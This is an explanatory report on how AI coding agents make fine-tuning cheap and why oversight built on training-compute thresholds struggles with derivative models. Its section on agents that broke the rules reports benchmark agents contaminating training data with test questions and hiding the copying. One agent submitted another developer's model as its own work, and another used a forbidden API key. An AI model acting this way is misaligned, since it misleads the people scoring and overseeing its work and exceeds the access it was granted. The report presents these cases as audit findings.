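# Governing cheap fine-tuning by AI agents

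## Fine-tuning, derivative models and why oversight was built on training compute

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on new data or rewards to change its behaviour. A law firm might use it to make a general model draft contracts in the firm's own style. It takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model. It also no longer requires an engineer, because coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code and use online services with little supervision, can now do the whole job from a plain-language request and publish the result. Most rules for advanced AI were written for the very large training runs of a handful of companies. Regulators had good reasons for that choice, based on how developers make language models.

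A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement, and training adjusts these numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of errors. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, puts the leading models at upwards of a trillion parameters and their pretraining text at tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning further adjusts the parameters of a pretrained model, called the base model, using far less data, usually on a narrow subject.

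In supervised fine-tuning, the new data are worked examples. A dental practice collects two thousand patient emails with the replies its receptionist sent, and the model learns to write similar replies. Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons. A newspaper's editors choose the better of two headlines for the same article, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they pick. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict the editors' choices, and developers use its scores to train the main model. Developers came to run these steps in a fixed order after supervised fine-tuning, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) outlines this pipeline. Reinforcement learning does not need human judges when a program can check the answer. An accountant who wants reliable spreadsheet formulas can have the model attempt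 each task many times, then run the formulas and reward the attempts that produce correct totals.

### Adapters, quantized copies and merges

A derivative is any model made from a base model. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so the derivative is as large as the original, which makes it awkward to store, and training it takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) kept the base model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called the adapter, which holds only the change.

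The saving comes from a piece of matrix algebra. Let W₀ be one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning learns a change with d × k entries. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. The number of entries to train falls from d × k to r × (d + k). Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A 12,288 by 12,288 weight matrix in that model has about 151 million entries, while the two thin matrices with r = 4 have about 98,000 in total. The researchers also adapted only some of the matrices, and the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB as full copies, but 354 GB as one base model with a hundred adapters.

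Hu and colleagues hypothesised that such a small change is enough because adapting a model to a task needs only a simple adjustment to what it learned in pretraining. Thinking Machines later tested this by training Llama and Qwen models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. The adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, which the company explains by how little information the adapter has to store. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, at roughly one bit per attempt (right or wrong), provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Some adapters are much larger. Adapting all of a model's layers worked better in the same experiments, and at rank 256 this gives the 8-billion-parameter model an adapter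 of 0.7 billion parameters.

An adapter does nothing without its base model. A user can either load the two together or add BA to W₀ once and save the sum as an ordinary full-sized model.

A quantized copy is the same model with its parameters stored at lower precision, and making one requires no training. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it takes up 4 GB and fits on much cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. Quantization can also reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites work that combined it with LoRA and cut memory needs fifteenfold.

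A merge combines the parameters of two or more models into one without further training. The simplest method is to take the average, ½(θ₁ + θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the full lists of parameters of the two models. Averaging two unrelated networks produces a useless model, because each network's internal units are in an arbitrary order and the average mixes units that do different jobs. Models with a common base keep their units in the same order. Their parameters also stay close together, which limits the harm from averaging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the possible damage grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters. Merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. A person with two fine-tuned models and no training budget can therefore sometimes produce a third with the skills of both.

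### Open weights and access through a company

All this assumes that the person has the model's parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Other models stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them through an interface that passes text in and out. Some developers also let customers fine-tune these models by uploading examples, which the company then uses to run the training. Chan and colleagues point out that this is easier for beginners but less flexible, since the company picks the method and need not disclose it. The company can also screen the data or refuse the job, though such filters may be easy to get round.

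Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without any filter, removing any that the developer supplied with it. Recalling the weights is not feasible either, because once copies are in circulation nobody can show that all of them have been deleted. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest open models at only about 1 TB. In late 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

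### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually expressed in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a serviceable estimate needs two numbers, the parameters P and the training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how to correct each parameter takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

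The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens: 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning this model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would reduce D, the number of training tokens, to 10 million and the estimate to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, one part in 3.6 million of the pretraining compute. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, one chip would need 26 years for the pretraining and about four minutes for the fine-tuning.

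An adapter lowers the count further, but only by about a third by Thinking Machines' estimate, because every token still has to pass through the whole base model. Adapters mainly save memory and storage. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model must first generate all its attempts, which the formula doesn't count. Large developers also fine-tune on a larger scale than the dental practice does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, with one case at about 14%. Those shares may have risen since, as developers have come to rely more on fine-tuning to improve their models.

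### Why regulators chose compute

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Compute thresholds are attractive partly because large training runs depend on physical infrastructure. They occupy thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, and only a few firms can make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that governments can detect, measure and, if necessary, deny computing power in ways they cannot with data, algorithms or finished models.

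Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for using training compute as a legal trigger. Developers settle P and D before they commit millions of dollars to a run, so they can report the expected compute before the model exists, whereas tests of what the model can do have to wait until it does. A cloud company can confirm the figure from its own usage data without seeing the customer's training text or design. Compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods makes a worse model, while a developer could cheaply tune a model to score badly on a regulator's test.

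Compute had also tracked capability closely. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by roughly 11%. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks, and Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models can do more damage if misused and attract more users who depend on them.

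A high compute threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups, because they can't afford to train models above it. On Heim and Koessler's rough and rather optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the final training run costs $7 million in chip time for a 10²⁵ FLOP model and $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) estimated in April 2025 that 11 providers worldwide had models above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which is few enough for a regulator to deal with directly.

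These advocates treated compute as only a rough proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, and they want thresholds to serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. The European Commission likewise calls compute "an imperfect proxy". The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. She worried that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for a threshold to be fixed in a statute.

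Heim and Koessler argued for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because the known scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and measuring every fine-tuned version again would burden many more people. The second reason is correct, but it is also the central problem, because a total that fine-tuning barely changes cannot reflect how much fine-tuning changes the model. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute. They proposed that evaluators fine-tune the base model during testing to learn in advance what others could get out of it. This puts the work on the upstream developer, which trained the base model, and it succeeds only to the extent that testers anticipate what downstream developers, who modify the model afterwards, will try.

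Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the underlying assumption most clearly, in a plan for halting AI development altogether. Training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and whatever people can train below the threshold is harmless. Ordinary regulation also assumes that an identifiable company is behind every large run. With open weights, the large run may have happened in another country some years ago, and the person now modifying the model needs only the resulting weights. Barnett deals with this by counting a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to do serious harm, which again means the decision must be made when the model is first released.

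Other developments besides fine-tuning also weaken the assumption. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and developers now also improve results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them still based their duties on training compute.

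### The warning of 2023

Chan and colleagues anticipated much of this in December 2023, eight months before the AI Act entered into force. Their paper argues, without experiments, from two trends: falling costs of fine-tuning and better ways for many people to share those costs.

Chan and colleagues argued that cheaper fine-tuning would widen misuse. They gave the example of a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. The price of fine-tuning does not affect the group's motives, but a model that guides its members through the work makes the attack easier, so more such groups would find it worth attempting. They expected cheap fine-tuning to help defenders less, because what states mostly lack is sensors in the right places and jurisdiction over the culprits. The argument is weakest on data. Removing a model's safeguards was already very cheap and required nothing hard to find,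 but teaching it dangerous knowledge it lacked might require material that is not public, a question the paper left open. Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not seem to help much with chemical weapons.

Cheap fine-tuning would change little if progress in algorithms soon let anyone pretrain a capable model from scratch. But by the paper's calculation, if a model costs $100 million to pretrain and the cost halves every nine months, it takes about 12 years to reach $1,000. Fine-tuning someone else's model gives people a capable one much sooner. The paper also mentions benefits of fine-tuning, such as safety research by poorly funded academics and versions of models for minority languages that no large developer would bother to make.

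Cost sharing threatened oversight more than it threatened security. If volunteers could pool their machines, or each train one skill and combine the results, many more models would need testing. Expert testing is slow and expensive, and the developers might well be anonymous. The workshop abstract of *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* warned of "diffusing responsibility for harms". For example, one company might train the base model, a stranger might fine-tune it, and somebody else might merge the result with a third party's work. If the merged model did harm, each could blame the others. The full paper only lists the difficulty of attributing liability among its questions for future research.

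## How an AI agent fine-tunes a model and what it costs

Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a website where people publish and download models. On December 4, 2025, two years after Chan and colleagues' warning, the company published *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM*, a guide to fine-tuning by conversation. In the guide's example job, the user types one sentence and a coding agent does nearly everything else.

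The agent works from a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that it reads when they are relevant to its task. The fine-tuning skill covers which chip to use for each size of model, when training an adapter is enough, and how to log in to the hub. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user installs it with one or two commands and supplies an access token, a kind of password that lets the agent create models under the user's account.

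### One job, from request to published model

The example request is to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 600 million parameters, on a public dataset of worked solutions to programming-contest problems. The agent first checks the dataset's format, because a wrong format is the most common reason training runs fail. Supervised fine-tuning needs a column of example conversations. One common kind of preference-based fine-tuning needs two columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected". If the user's columns have other names, the agent can write code to convert them. The check runs on an ordinary processor and costs a fraction of a penny.

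The agent then chooses the training method and the hardware. The user can ask for supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For models above 3 billion parameters, the agent switches to an adapter without being told. For the small model in the example, it picks supervised fine-tuning and the cheapest suitable machine. It then shows the user a short plan with the hardware, expected time, expected cost and name of the new model, and asks whether to submit the job.

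If the user agrees, the agent sends the job to Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face elsewhere describes a job as a command, a software package to run it in and a choice of hardware, plus optional settings and passwords. The user gets a job number and a web page with live charts, and can close the laptop while the job runs. If the user later asks about progress, the agent reads the logs and summarises them. If the chip has run out of memory, the agent suggests smaller batches or a bigger machine.

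When training ends, the job uploads the model to the user's account on the hub. With one more sentence, the user can request a quantized copy that runs on a home computer. The guide doesn't make clear whether the new model will be public or private, and several readers asked about this under the post.

### Where a person still decides

The user chooses the base model and the data and approves the plan. No step requires anyone to check what the model will learn from the data. The agent checks column names and formats, so a dataset of phishing emails with the right columns would pass as easily as one of customer-service replies.

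The approval is also only a question in a chat window. A job can run without it, because the access token already lets the agent submit jobs. The guide includes Codex's option for never asking permission, but only in a command that checks whether the skill's instructions have loaded.

Hugging Face later released *ML Intern*, an agent built specifically for this work, which can run with or without human approval. In chat mode, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern*, the agent asks before risky operations. In "headless" mode, the user gives a single instruction, such as to fine-tune Llama on a dataset, and the agent approves its own steps. Skipping human approval therefore takes no technical skill. The approval step mainly protects the user from an unwanted bill, and a user who means to do harm would approve the operations.

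### The bill

Twenty minutes at $0.75 an hour costs $0.25. The agent quoted $0.30, and Hugging Face puts the total cost at about $0.30.

That money buys a small amount of training. The machine in the example has an Nvidia T4, an older chip that at half its top speed gets through about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations in twenty minutes, some 250 million times fewer than the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For a model of this size, that is just enough for 10,000 examples of a thousand tokens each. It is a reasonable demonstration, and for a dental practice's emails it might be all that anyone needs. For a full run Hugging Face suggests budgeting more:

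| Size of model | Suggested machine | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | t4-small | $1–2 |
| 1–3 billion | t4-medium or a10g-small | $5–15 |
| 3–7 billion | a10g-large or a100-large, with an adapter | $15–40 |

The guide is inconsistent about larger models. Its introduction gives a limit of 70 billion parameters, a passage on adapters mentions 13 billion on a single chip, and the hardware section describes the tool as unsuitable above 7 billion. The 7 billion limit is the safest to assume, since the guide gives no prices for anything larger.

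Customers can still fine-tune larger models through other companies. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, is a hosted service for customising open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi with supervised or reinforcement learning. The customer writes the training loop and Together AI runs the machines. The price of renting chips gives a minimum cost for such work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assumes $2.50 to $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip that performs just under 1,000 trillion operations a second. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At half that speed, this takes 2.4 chip-hours and costs about $7. A real job would cost more, because some attempts fail and the hosting company adds its margin. The model also takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, too much for one 80 GB card, so the work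 has to be spread over several cards or start from a quantized copy. But even at ten times the minimum, about $70, an ordinary person could afford it.

Using the agent also costs money, billed by the token. Rank and colleagues traced one job in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked for nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62, compared with $23 to $28 for the chip. The thirty-cent job needs far less work from the agent, but even a tenth of that fee, about 46 cents, would be more than the cost of the training. Fees also vary widely between agents. For what appears to be a full set of 28 jobs, Rank and colleagues paid $600 to $750 with Claude Opus 4.6, over $20 a job, and under $35 with several OpenAI models, less than $1.25 a job.

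The chip time for a short run on a model with fewer than a billion parameters costs pennies when somebody else has already prepared the data. A full run on a model of 3 to 7 billion parameters costs tens of dollars.

### Measuring the results

Hugging Face's guide shows that the process works from end to end, but it doesn't measure whether training on the contest solutions made Qwen3-0.6B better at programming.

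Rank and colleagues, most of them at research institutes in Tübingen, built a test of how well AI agents fine-tune models. For each job, they gave the agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no training code, data or settings. The four base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, SmolLM and Gemma families. The seven benchmarks covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, short Python programs, function calling (turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program), creative writing and health advice. Each agent had 28 jobs, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. The agents could not train on the benchmark's own questions or hand in a different model. A language model then inspected the code for cheating, and any job it flagged received the base model's original score.

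To combine the benchmarks, the researchers compared each base model with the official version that its developer had trained to follow instructions. Each benchmark i gets a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

so a benchmark counts for more when the developers' own training achieved less. Competition mathematics, where the official models gained about 27 points, counts three times as much as function calling, where they gained about 83.

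The job that cost $4.62 shows how an agent spends ten hours, and a human engineer would recognise most of the steps. The task was to train Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, to write Python functions. Claude Opus 4.5 made a to-do list, tested the untrained model (which solved none of 20 problems), searched the web for a suitable dataset and wrote a training script that used an adapter. It also wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first run, on 203,178 examples, timed out 38% of the way through after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing configuration file and scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it started a last run on up to 30,000 examples, which scored 37.3%.

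In the March 2026 version, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. Part of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because an untrained base model often fails a test by putting the answer in the wrong form. On the science questions, which are multiple choice, the base models scored 8.5%, while guessing would give 25%. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%, and only five of the agents they tested did better. They expected that agents could reach around 30% mostly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

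On narrow tasks, though, agents sometimes outperform the developers' own teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent-tuned SmolLM3 scored 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained its model for tool use. An agent also scored 33% on the science questions with Gemma, compared with 31% for Google's version. The agents have not reproduced the developers' work, because they tuned each model for a single test, while the official models have to handle many tasks. But a person who orders a fine-tune usually wants it for one purpose, so these narrow wins matter more for oversight than the agents' average results.

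Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and always as a second stage. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) gives agents tasks that call for reinforcement learning, some in environments where the model has to act and see what happens. In one case, an agent raised a model's score on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, from 5.97 to 93.28 with a supervised warm-up and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. ALFWorld was the only one of six tasks on which reinforcement learning of this kind gave the best final result. On a search task the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise.

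### Agents that broke the rules

Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of contamination or use of forbidden models across five agents in one round of audits. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 of the science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which hid the copying from a simple search. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen model as its own work.

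In another case, the researchers left an OpenAI access key in the workspace for scoring and forbade any other use. Two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote in its log that it was not allowed to generate data with the key. About four and a half hours later, after several failed runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

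The 89% on function calling came from the same agent and deserves some caution. In its 12 function-calling runs, the agent trained on the test's questions for three of the four base models, an easy mistake because the hub stores those questions under the label "train". A flagged run gets the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run, but Rank and colleagues concede that their automated judge can miss cheating and can also flag cheating that didn't happen.

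These cases show that anyone checking a small training run cannot assume the person who ordered the model knows how it was made. Someone who approved a plan to train on open data would not have learned from the plan that the agent later used a forbidden key or swapped in another model. Finding out required reading the logs and scripts, which contained the evidence and, in Kimi's case, a plain admission.

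### Scores since March 2026

A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the model GLM-5.2.

| Model or agent | Weighted average | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
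| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| Best agent in the ICML version | 27.9% | *PostTrainBench* |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

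In March the best agent had closed a little over a third of the gap between the untrained models and the official ones. By November the figure was 72%, well above the level that Rank and colleagues thought formatting alone could reach. The function-calling result also held across all four base models, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and TrainExplorer 92%, compared with 85% for the official versions. Competition mathematics and creative writing remained far behind.

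Small differences in these tables mean little, because the same agent's score varies between papers. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' runs, 19.0% in the TrainExplorer comparison and 23.2% in a third paper, which used a different chip. This variation is too small to explain the rise from 23% to 39%.

Better models account for some of the rise, and better instructions for the rest. The third paper, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a fixed set of tools and rules for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. GPT-5.4 improved from 23.2% to 26.9%, a gain no larger than the spread between papers, although both figures come from the same set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 12.1% to 19.6%. This result matters more for governance because DeepSeek's model is open-weight, and when someone runs an agent on their own hardware, no provider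 is monitoring what the agent does. There seems to be a lower limit on model size for now, as a smaller model with 35 billion parameters performed poorly in the same paper.

TrainExplorer addresses a different weakness, agents' tendency to stick with their first idea. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites research in which agents repaired broken code and retrained repeatedly but rarely changed strategy in response to the results. TrainExplorer's agents choose from methods described in over 300 research papers and change one component at a time, so that they can tell what helped. They switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Other researchers want to train the agent itself to fine-tune models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes practice tasks whose records can serve as fine-tuning data for this purpose.

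Hugging Face's ML Intern makes much of this available to ordinary users. It reads papers, follows their citations to datasets, and trains and tests models on rented machines. When Aymeric Roucher announced the tool, he reported that it had raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the graduate-level science questions from 10% to 32% in under ten hours, compared with a best of 22.99% for Claude Code. It had found two datasets through the benchmark's own paper, added seven filtered variants of other datasets, and trained twelve times. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 32% still reflects rather little knowledge of science.

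### Adapters without a training job

All of these systems still run a training job, which takes time on a machine that its owner could, in principle, monitor. Another line of research avoids the training job. *Text-to-LoRA*, a 2025 paper from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, presents a neural network that takes a user's description of a task, a sentence or two long, and outputs a finished adapter in a single pass.

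The network is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a numerical summary of the description and produces the two thin matrices, B and A, for each layer that the adapter changes. The Sakana researchers trained it in two ways. In one, they trained it to reproduce existing adapters, and for nine benchmark tasks its versions matched the originals. In the other, they trained it directly on several hundred tasks, scoring each adapter by how well the base model did the task with it. On tasks not used in training, the resulting adapters beat a single adapter trained on all the training tasks together, but fell short of adapters trained for each specific task. They also needed a description that fitted the task.

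*Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, from the same year, generates adapters from a handful of sample prompts, without answers, instead of a description. It reports using up to 12,000 times less computation than full fine-tuning, and average gains of up to 30% on unseen tasks over the best adapter the generator was trained on.

Somebody still has to train the generator, and it works only with the base model it was trained for. It can also supply little specialised knowledge that is missing from both the base model and the description, so adding such knowledge would still require data and a training run. But once a generator is public, a person can make another adapter by running it briefly on a single home computer. This process involves no dataset to screen and no training job that a cloud company could notice.

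## Derivative models on public hubs: counts, uploaders and removals

Even if nobody observed a model's training, people can see the model once its maker publishes it, usually on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the hub's download history, describes it as the main platform worldwide for sharing open weights. Each model there has its own repository, a folder of files with a web page, and researchers count the public repositories to estimate how many derivatives exist. For Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, totals published in 2026 range from 113,000 to over 300,000. Part of the difference is due to growth, but most is due to different rules about what to include.

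### Following the tags

Counts of derivative models rely on what uploaders declare. The uploader enters the base model in a field on the model's page, in the form "organisation/model", and the hub turns the entry into a searchable tag. The tag can also include how the two models are related: adapter, fine-tune, quantized copy or merge. To count Qwen's derivatives, a researcher collects every repository tagged with a Qwen model as its base.

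Uploaders can leave the base-model field empty. Training software often fills it in for them, but not always usefully. One adapter listed in August 2026 names a folder on the machine that trained it, so someone counting derivatives can't use the entry to trace the adapter to its base model. An entry that looks correct may also be false, and checking it requires comparing the models themselves.

Chains of derivatives complicate the count further. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model will correctly name Unsloth's repository as the base. Someone counting derivatives will credit that model to Unsloth if they follow the tags one step, or to Qwen if they follow the whole chain. The choice matters because Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen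 and Google, according to a passage from Hugging Face's summer report that Constellation Research quotes.

### The totals for 2026

The summer report covers January to August 2026, when the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. That is about 2,500 more each day. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models together, and Google had 82,506. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day, so roughly one new public model in thirteen declared a Qwen base. By the end of November the hub had more than 3 million public models and over 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

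A slightly smaller total, probably from the spring, comes with a breakdown by type:

| Developer of the base model | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 21 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 940 |

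Seven in ten of Qwen's derivatives are adapters. The share is 97% for Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators and has nearly 39,000 derivatives from 17 base models. Fine-tunes outnumber adapters only for Meta. These labels describe the uploaded file, not necessarily how the model was trained. If someone merges an adapter into its base model before uploading, the result is normally labelled a fine-tune.

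The breakdown also has a column for merges, which is zero for all twenty developers. People have published many merges, so the count must have left them out or put them under "other". The quantized figures look low too. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face's summer report found 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers. That is three times the quantized total in the table, and a few months' growth cannot explain the gap.

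The twenty developers' models together have about 424,000 declared derivatives, roughly a sixth of the hub's public models at the time. The rest are original models, derivatives of less popular models, or undeclared derivatives, and the tags don't show how many fall into each group.

### Why the Qwen totals differ

Hugging Face's spring report, published in March 2026, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included "all models that tag Qwen" (Hugging Face, 2026). Uploaders can add "qwen" as a keyword without filling in the base-model field, and the larger figure presumably includes such models. It may also include models that were not built from Qwen but were tagged for another reason, for instance because a Qwen model wrote their training data.

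The highest figure comes from Alibaba, which told Fortune (2026) by email in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. The website of CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives that number alongside the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that Alibaba also counted models elsewhere, probably on ModelScope, its own hub. But Alibaba has an incentive to define derivatives broadly, and the 300,000 is hard to check from outside.

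| Published | Qwen derivatives | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | derivatives on Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | everything on Hugging Face that tags Qwen | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | derivatives on Hugging Face | Constellation Research |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba's own total, apparently for several hubs | Fortune |
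| November 2026 | over 170,000 | derivatives on Hugging Face | 凤凰网 |

The three figures for declared derivatives on Hugging Face are nearly consistent. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, growth from 113,000 to 151,448 would take six or seven months, but the two reports came out five months apart. The spring figure was therefore probably either a month or two old when it was published or counted under a slightly different rule.

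*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a narrower count to measure which open language models people build on. It starts from a list of about 1,500 prominent models and counts a derivative only if it is tagged as derived from one of them and has more than five lifetime downloads. It leaves out conversions to GGUF and to MLX, a similar format for Apple computers, because people repeatedly upload small popular models in these formats. If the summer total of 151,448 includes the 28,531 GGUF copies, leaving them out would cut it by 19%.

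The filters also change the ranking. In the breakdown above, Qwen has less than twice as many derivatives as Google. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Google stayed at about 10%. A month's additions would differ from an all-time total anyway, but Lambert and Brand also exclude image generators and models that only classify or index text, and these probably make up much of Google's total.

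The five-download rule suits a study of popularity because it removes abandoned experiments and some spam. Lambert and Brand blame spam that passed the filter for a spike in June 2024. The rule is less suitable for oversight, because a model that helps someone commit fraud can do harm with only one user. Three people sharing such a model through a public repository could easily stay under the limit.

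### A few models take nearly all the downloads

In the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. On a hub of 2.96 million models, that is about 44,000 repositories, with the other 2.9 million sharing the remaining 0.8%. In the spring report, the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

The two reports disagree about how many models have few downloads. In March Hugging Face wrote that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. Lifetime downloads can't fall, and the hub had begun the year with 2.43 million models. Even if every model added between March and August had stayed below 200 downloads, the share below 200 in August would be at most about 59%. The reports must have defined downloads differently or counted different sets of models. In either case, at least a million public models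 have hardly any recorded users.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. The hub recorded about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that a computer can search them by meaning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over more than five years, so the two sources are almost certainly counting different things. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server that hosts the model's files, and automated software tests may fetch the same small model many times a day. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one to the count.

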